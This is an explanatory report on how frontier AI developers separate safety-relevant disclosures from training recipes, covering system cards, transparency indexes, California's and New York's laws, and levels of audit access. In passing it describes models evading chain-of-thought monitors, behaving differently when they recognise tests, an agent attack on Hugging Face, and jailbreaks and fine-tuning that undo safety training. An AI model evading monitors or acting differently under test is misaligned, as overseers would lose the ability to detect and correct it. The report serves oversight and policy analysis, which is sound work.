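# Separating Safety-Relevant Disclosures from Capability Recipes in Frontier AI Reporting

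## What frontier AI developers report and what a training recipe is

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the best performance reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the leaders. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish long documents on what the models can do in dangerous fields and how often their safeguards fail, but very little on how they built them. Regulators and auditors need the safety information to judge whether a company is controlling its risks. Developers guard the construction details, called the training recipe, because a rival could use them to build a comparable model sooner and for less money. However, some facts about how a company trained a model also help show whether the model should be trusted.

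### How a frontier model is made

A developer starts by gathering text, images, audio and video from crawled web pages, public datasets, licensed archives, users' conversations, paid writers and the output of earlier models. It then cleans the data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an item-by-item scoring by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes a sample answer from an imaginary developer. In it, the developer strips web formatting, deletes duplicates, sorts the data by language, removes child abuse imagery and material that also appears in tests, and cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

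In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) after each error. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. The secrets here are the data mix (the shares of code, scientific papers, forums and so on), the architecture, the number of parameters, and settings such as the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments at each point in the run.

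Developers find good settings by trial, and the trials cost money. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual score of how much AI companies disclose, includes a rare cost breakdown from IBM. Its small Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for later stages. IBM spent as much on the search as on the final pretraining run, and a rival who already had the settings could skip the search. The proportions vary between developers. Writer, which also builds models for businesses, spent about $6 million of its $7–8 million on compute and about $1.5 million on research and development.

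Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable product. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Each task comes with a setting to act in, such as a code repository or a simulated office computer, and developers call the task and setting together an environment. Current models also write out their reasoning before answering, in text called a chain of thought. Developers do not disclose which environments they use, who wrote them or how the graders award points. They also use post-training to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions, so the same stage produces much of the model's skill and good conduct.

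Finally, the developer puts safeguards around the finished model: filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse or unauthorised actions, and limits on who gets access. Secrecy about these safeguards is meant to hinder attackers rather than rivals, because the wording of a filter may show an attacker how to get past it but reveals little about how to build a model.

### The documents and their readers

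The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers refusals, resistance to attack, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The printed version has about one page on data and training, and more than 25 on whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

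A safety framework is a standing policy in which a company names the risks it tracks, sets thresholds in advance and commits to safeguards for each. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which required the company to apply safeguards even to internal use.

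Other documents serve narrower purposes. In a risk report, a developer assesses the overall danger from its models at a given date, whether or not it is releasing one. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some disclosures are now legally required, such as a public summary of training data in the European Union.

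Who reads a document matters as much as what it contains. Anything a company publishes is also available to its rivals and would-be attackers. A regulator bound by confidentiality can read protected material and act on it, though government files can leak and officials change jobs. An auditor under contract may see more than the public or a regulator, on terms the developer has agreed to. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of audits. They propose that auditors see sensitive material under protection, for instance by having a few members of the team read it on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public would receive a summarised or redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full version.

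OpenAI has already shared material with outside evaluators that it did not release to the public. Before it released its o3 model in 2025, it gave evaluators early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through its development, and also gave the UK's AI Security Institute an early version of the safeguards.

### Why developers withhold

Commercial value is the most obvious reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information about compute because they regard their investment in it as a core competitive advantage. If such information leaks, the developer bears the loss, which shrinks as competitors work out the same things for themselves. Since the aim is to keep the information from competitors, a confidentiality agreement provides much of the protection needed, particularly if it also bars the reader from working for a rival for some time.

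The spread of dangerous capability is more serious. If a recipe yields a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, anyone with the recipe and enough chips could build the same model without the safeguards. The harm would fall on third parties, and damages for breach of contract would not undo it. Hostile states and thieves, who sign no agreements, are among those the developer must keep out. Protection therefore has to come from security, which means keeping few copies, allowing few readers, guarding the machines, and sometimes keeping no written record outside the developer's premises.

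Direct misuse concerns information that an attacker can use immediately, without training anything. Examples are a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its refusal training) and a known blind spot in a monitor. Other developers may need this information, since their models may have the same weakness. The sensible protection is to delay publication until the developer has repaired the fault and warned those affected.

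Companies also have motives for secrecy that they are less likely to advertise. Wan and colleagues observe that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one. They add that publishing risk results could expose a company to liability. Neither motive is about protecting the public or a training recipe. An overseer who is told that something is confidential therefore has good grounds to ask why, because the reason determines whether the material needs protection and what kind.

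Security can also be a weaker reason for secrecy than one might expect. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored describe how they prevent theft of their models, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions.

### Two tests

Information is safety-relevant if it would change a competent overseer's judgement of a model's risk or of the adequacy of its safeguards. A training recipe is the set of methods, data choices, architecture and settings that would let a competent rival reproduce a model's capability sooner or with less compute.

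| Item | Would it change an overseer's judgement? | Would it save a rival time or compute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold result, such as "Critical" in cybersecurity | Yes: it decides which safeguards the model needs | Hardly: a rival learns only that the level is within reach | Safety-relevant |
| Jailbreak success rate | Yes | No | Safety-relevant |
| Working jailbreak prompts | Yes, if the overseer wants to repeat the test | No, but an attacker could use them at once | Safety-relevant, with a risk of direct misuse |
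| Share of dangerous requests that a monitor catches | Yes | No | Safety-relevant |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Yes: a large overlap makes the score unreliable | Hardly | Safety-relevant |
| Whether graders read the chain of thought | Yes: it affects how far the written reasoning is good evidence | Little as a yes or no; more with the grader's design | Safety-relevant in short form |
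| Total training compute | Somewhat: a large jump is a reason for fresh tests | Somewhat: it shows what scale was enough | Weakly both |
| Parameter count | Seldom | Somewhat: it narrows the choice of size | Mostly recipe |
| Data mix | In part: the share of hazardous biology, for example | Yes | Recipe, with a safety-relevant part |
| List of RL environments | Yes: it shows what the model has practised | Yes: it shows which tasks are worth building | Both |
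| Method of alignment training | Yes | Often | Both |
| Learning-rate schedule | No | Yes | Recipe |

An expert could dispute several of these judgements, but those at the ends of the range are fairly secure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold. That matters a great deal to an overseer but doesn't show a rival how to achieve the same result. By contrast, a learning-rate schedule could save a rival many trial runs, and it is hard to think of a safety finding that would depend on it.

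Whether a disclosure is safe to publish often depends on how detailed it is. For o3, OpenAI stated that its monitor for biological risk caught 98.7% of the dangerous requests in a test and missed four, which implies a test of only about 300 requests. Both numbers are useful to an overseer. The requests themselves would be more useful, but publishing them might also help someone evade the monitor.

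RL environments are a harder case, because a model that has practised on near copies of a test can pass it without having learned anything general. OpenAI tested whether Astra would leave alone a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut planted in a difficult hacking exercise. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how that test related to the model's training and which alignment tests it had built only after that training. A complete list of environments would let an overseer check whether a model had practised on near copies of its tests, but it would also show competitors what to train on.

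Developers can sometimes avoid this problem. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. A good score on those prompts is evidence that the model also resists unfamiliar attacks, and OpenAI could report it without describing the attacker or the training. The reader still has to take OpenAI's word that it kept the attacker out of training.

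Alignment training is hard to treat that way. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer would want to know whether the model misbehaves less or has become better at avoiding flags, since OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. Knowing what the company rewarded would help answer this, but the rewards and the pretraining data are central parts of the recipe.

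### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition appeared in December 2025, is the fullest measurement of what developers disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average company earned 40.69 points, with 27% of the available points for resources, 46% for the model and 49% for its use.

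The scores below are the percentage of indicators satisfied in each of five areas. Data properties, compute and model information are closely related to the training recipe, while risks and mitigations (the Index's word for safeguards) concern safety.

| Company | Data properties | Compute | Model information | Risks | Model mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
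| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| Google | 0 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Meta | 20 | 22 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 44 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| xAI | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Average of all 13 | 15 | 26 | 38 | 32 | 37 |

Each area has only four to nine indicators, so one answer can move a score by as much as 25 points. Even so, the companies differed in what they disclosed, and withholding the recipe did not reliably mean withholding safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld almost all of the recipe but disclosed a fair amount about risks and mitigations. Meta and DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models, disclosed more about the model than about its risks. IBM disclosed nearly everything, while xAI disclosed almost nothing.

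Companies disclosed slightly more about how they acquired their data than about what it contained, with an average score of 31% for data acquisition. Roughly half of the companies described the stages of training and their objectives, fewer than in earlier editions, and only IBM released code for training and running its model. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI one point out of 34 on resources for o3, because OpenAI named its web crawler and explained how website owners can block it.

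Several of the gaps have little to do with protecting recipes. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence that their mitigations work. None released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the mitigation tests, although releasing the prompts could in some cases help an attacker.

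The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators out of 100, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of invited companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. No fourth edition appears to have followed. In mid-October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the Index as being in its third edition.

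The models in that edition date from 2025, and newer documents show only small changes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source of text. It also names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that generated synthetic training data. OpenAI had disclosed neither the public datasets nor the synthetic sources for o3. But the summary gives quantities only as ticked boxes. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest box on the form, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which covers both 11 trillion and 100 trillion, and it gave no proportions for the mix.

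Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI says it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. This count alone is not enough to determine total compute, which also depends on the type of chip, the length of the run and how fully the chips were used.

Even companies that release their models openly tend to withhold their data choices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights (the trained parameters), data and training code together. A developer that publishes its weights has already let competitors copy the finished model, so if it still withholds the data recipe, that is presumably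 because the recipe would help them build the next one or because the list of sources could expose the developer to copyright claims.

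## The view that results and safeguard status are enough

The simplest way to keep a training recipe secret is to leave it out of all reports, including those to the regulator. Developers would instead tell overseers what a model can do, how it behaves, which safeguards protect it and how often those safeguards fail.

There is a good case for this view, because a model does harm through its behaviour. If two models are equally able to help someone build a biological weapon, and equally likely to refuse, they pose the same danger in that respect however their developers trained them. An overseer who knows what a model can do and how likely it is to refuse can decide whether the company may release it, to whom and with which safeguards. Few governments have the staff to judge training methods, and because methods change quickly, rules about results should also last longer than rules about methods.

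Results are also fairly easy to check. An outside tester can rerun a test on the finished model without entering the developer's offices or reading its code. And since a rival learns little from a score about how to match it, the developer can publish it and let academics, journalists and customers look for mistakes, whereas a recipe shared in confidence can be checked only by the few auditors who see it.

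### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) states this view clearly. It proposes a law covering only the largest developers, with possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would publish a "secure development framework", which is its plan for assessing and reducing the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and of harm from misaligned autonomous models. It would also certify that it was following the plan. When it released a model, it would publish a system card summarising its tests, the results and the safeguards.

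Anthropic did not ask developers to disclose their data, compute or training methods. It wrote that the approach would help set a baseline for how responsible labs train their models, but none of the documents it listed would describe training. It wanted light rules because evaluation methods go out of date within months, and rigid government standards would too.

To help enforce the scheme, Anthropic wanted the law to forbid developers from lying about whether they complied with their frameworks. An employee who knew of such a lie could then report a clear legal violation and rely on existing whistleblower protections. Anthropic's list of minimum standards includes neither outside audits nor a right for officials to read unredacted documents.

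The proposal would have required little new work from the leading companies. Anthropic itself pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. The public would have benefited because companies could not have withdrawn these disclosures as their models became more powerful.

### California's SB 53

California adopted much the same approach on 29 September 2025, when Senate Bill 53 became law. The act, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its most demanding requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

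A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

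A developer that releases a model must publish a transparency report. Most of the required items are basic, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough, so a developer could comply without naming a dataset, describing a training method or stating how much compute it used.

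Models that a company uses only internally get less public attention. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. A California Legislature bill analysis shows that an earlier draft required public disclosure of such assessments. The amendments that removed this requirement also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

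Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, hurts nobody and does limited damage. The developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

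Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature said that publishing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office will instead publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, which must also leave out trade secrets. Because so few companies train models of this size, the statistics may have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous.

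### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law and adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. The two laws differ mainly in how quickly reports are due and which office receives them.

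| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours in some cases |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Quarterly, under current state guidance |
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
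| Registration | None | Large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports open to the public | No | No |

New York seems better equipped to ask questions. Its new office can write rules, and according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. But the public will see no more incident reports than in California, because the reports are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

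Confidential reports also tend to stay in the state that received them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials see the risks without revealing them to rivals, although each additional reader would increase the chance of a leak.

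### Redaction and trade secrets

Both states let developers redact what they publish. In California, a developer may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the grounds in the version of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025 included trade secrets, confidential information, public safety and the privacy of employees and customers.

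Anthropic had proposed a tighter standard for redactions in system cards. It would have allowed redaction of information that could compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model, and it did not mention trade secrets.

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), two weeks before SB 53 became law, that such clauses could let developers remove the substance from their reports. He examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. His argument starts from the legal definition of a trade secret, which covers much more than training recipes. Almost any information qualifies if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. This can include testing procedures, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability.

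The last example is awkward for the view that results are enough, because a developer could claim in good faith that a capability level is itself a trade secret and remove it from the report. Supporters of this view assume that a capability level is safe to publish because it reveals so little.

Hattingh worried about honest redactions as well as dishonest ones. If a company invented a very efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea, the company could lawfully remove the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge the result. Another company might have an arguable claim to trade secrecy but really want to hide the information for a less respectable reason. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody challenges the claim, and the bills contained no procedure for challenging one.

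One could reply that the redacted information still exists, since the developer has to keep the original for five years and an investigator could later compare it with the published version. The description and justification of each redaction also give readers some idea of what is missing. An unnecessary redaction would arguably make the document non-compliant, and the attorney general could sue. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risk if they report a violation to the attorney general. This may be the most useful check, because these employees are likely to know what was redacted.

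These protections work better after a disaster than before one. Hattingh pointed out that California's bill, unlike the other three, did not give the attorney general a right to request the unredacted framework, and neither does the act as passed. The attorney general would presumably have to use general investigative powers and need some reason to suspect a problem. Even then, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

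Hattingh proposed that the law forbid trade-secret redactions of anything the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact it on other grounds, such as national security. He also proposed that developers submit their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing from the company and considering other ways to disclose the substance. Several US rules on hazardous chemicals and fracking already allow such challenges. He thought it urgent to settle the matter because a company that has come to expect secrecy may later have a stronger constitutional claim against disclosure.

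Both changes seem sensible, but they would not stop a developer from writing less. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and summarize its assessments. It can do much of this in general terms, leaving no redactions for anyone to contest. The confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services have the same problem. The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it gives no right to redact these summaries, but the developer still decides what goes into them.

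### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a measure of progress that went beyond these legal duties, and neither explained how it had achieved the progress. Anthropic's measure of how far AI now does the work of building AI appeared in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

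The R&D Automation Index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

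Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. An overseer can reasonably conclude that people's role changed a great deal in six months, and that errors or sabotage by the model could now affect more of the work. A rival learns that this degree of automation is possible, but not how to achieve it.

The change's effect on the pace of research is harder to determine. If staff gave Claude many routine tasks, the share could rise substantially while difficult decisions took as long as before. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Another company might get a different figure from the same records.

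The oversight figures have a similar gap. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 out of more than a billion. A count of blocks doesn't show how many harmful decisions the monitor let through, which an overseer would also want to know. A low block rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. To tell these apart, someone would have to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor caught.

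Even so, the index supplies data that was missing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argued that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how much of their AI research companies have automated, or whether human oversight can keep up. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The index is voluntary too, so Anthropic could stop publishing it if the figures became uncomfortable.

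Two months later METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to answer the question the index leaves open. It reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that showing exactly what drove the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap.

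METR could publish its conclusion, as supporters of outcome reporting would expect, but it reached that conclusion by looking at material that Anthropic thought too useful to competitors to release. Readers who have only the conclusion must rely on METR's judgement.

### OpenAI's perplexity data

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that AI companies typically treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets. The measure is log-perplexity. To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model has not trained on and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

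log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, and worse predictors score higher. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own internal code as the text.

The table gives the approximate values that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The middle column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

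| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. They would not exceed a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not propose a value for the first limit (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

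A fall in one company's score on the same text is good evidence that its pretraining is improving. An overseer could treat a sharp fall as a reason to demand new tests, even before anyone knows what the model can do. The figure is also hard to misuse. Pachocki conceded that it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but they cannot learn from it which data or architecture produced the improvement.

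An overseer cannot learn from the score which dangerous abilities a model has. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which values, and that he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The measure also misses progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on it. OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became far more capable in those years, but a regulator who watched only perplexity would have thought that very little had changed.

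Comparing companies is also difficult because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft showed that it is sometimes possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same text with the same tokenizer. It reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For other developers, Microsoft suggested reporting bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer. They would also need a shared test set, since few companies would want to give OpenAI's internal code to their competitors or have their models judged on it.

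The release also weakens some arguments for secrecy. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspects that the redacted part of METR's report on Anthropic includes similar scores, and argues that they cannot be very sensitive commercially because OpenAI published its own. Calvin has no inside knowledge of the report, but when one company publishes such scores, it is fair to ask another why it cannot.

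### How an accurate result can mislead

Even a complete and honest list of results can be misleading, because a test result depends on the test as well as on the model.

Test results depend heavily on how much effort goes into the test. If a model breaks into a practice computer system in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once. A developer could report either figure for the same model. Better tools or further training can raise the result again. OpenAI treats pretraining as the source of latent abilities that prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then draw out, and the record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests how much a developer can draw out later. A test of a model at release therefore shows what the testers managed to get from it, which may be well below what others could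 get from it.

Developers could solve this problem by reporting the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the money spent on each test. These details would reveal almost nothing about the recipe. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and results but does not specify these details, which would be easy to add.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that would misuse its access in ordinary work might behave well in an exercise that looks artificial, and the developer could then truthfully report no misbehaviour. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase in future models and the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. A developer can usefully report how often a model mentioned in its chain of thought that it suspected a test, but that figure excludes cases where the model suspected one and didn't mention it.

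The test questions may also have been in the model's training data. Suppose 50 of a test's 100 questions were, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 20 of the rest. It scores 70% overall but only 40% on the new questions. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this error is fairly harmless because it makes the model look more capable than it is, which may lead to stricter safeguards. The error is dangerous in a test of refusals, because a model trained to refuse the requests in the test will look safer than it is, and attackers will not limit themselves to those requests.

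An outside tester can reduce this risk by writing new questions and keeping them from the developer. But even a new question may resemble something the model practised in reinforcement learning, and the test result would not show this. The developer could report that it searched for overlap and found little. To check this, someone outside the company would need to search the training data and reinforcement learning environments, or watch the developer do it.

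## The view that overseers need training details in confidence

Supporters of confidential access accept that outsiders must sometimes examine a developer's training data. They would let the overseer see anything relevant to a model's risk, including other parts of the training recipe, and give the public the conclusions. Their concern is therefore who may read a fact, rather than whether it may leave the company.

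The main argument for confidential disclosure is that many training details, such as the list of reinforcement learning environments, are useful for both safety and competition. If overseers and rivals read the same document, the developer must either reveal these details to rivals or withhold them from overseers. But an inspector who builds no models and is not allowed to share the list can do the developer little commercial harm.

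Confidential access also lets auditors follow up on questions that arise during an investigation. An auditor who notices that a model hides its mistakes from a monitor, for example, would want to know whether a grader penalised the mistakes it could see. A standard reporting form is unlikely to cover that question, but an auditor who can read training records and talk to staff can look for the answer.

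Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that such scrutiny can deter developers from taking risks. They point out that other industries already give inspectors access to confidential information. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person. Financial auditors read a company's private accounts under confidentiality rules, and investors see only the auditors' opinion and the published figures.

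### The ladder of access

Casper and colleagues divide access to a model into three main levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. White-box access covers everything inside the model: its weights, its activations (the values it computes while processing a text) and its gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further.

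"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" uses a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the company built and uses the model. This includes documents, code, training data, settings, the company's own test results and help from its staff.

| Access | Tests it makes possible | What it exposes of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Standard test sets; jailbreaks written by hand or found by automated trial and error | Almost nothing |
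| Grey-box | Attacks guided by the model's probabilities | Little |
| White-box | Attacks guided by gradients; study of the model's internal workings; fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | Architecture and size, and the model itself if the auditor can copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Checks of training data and methods; tests aimed at gaps in the company's own testing | Potentially all of it |

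White-box access helps most with finding worst-case behaviour. A tester looking for a jailbreak through a chat window has to guess, but one with access to gradients can see which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Fine-tuning is useful because refusal training may hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

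Access to a model's internals can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Testing it on many questions might turn up no examples, but the auditor could have asked the wrong questions. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

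However, an auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot inspect its training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child abuse imagery that others had overlooked. Information about a company's internal tests is also useful, because an auditor can then spend its time on what the company did not test. Even the fine-tuning test works better with the developer's code and settings, which may have taken weeks or months to get right.

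The two kinds of access also differ in their risk of leaks. A developer can let auditors run computations on the weights through a controlled interface without letting them copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It permits all the white-box tests in the table, although building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. A document about training methods has no equally simple safeguard, because an auditor who reads it learns the methods.

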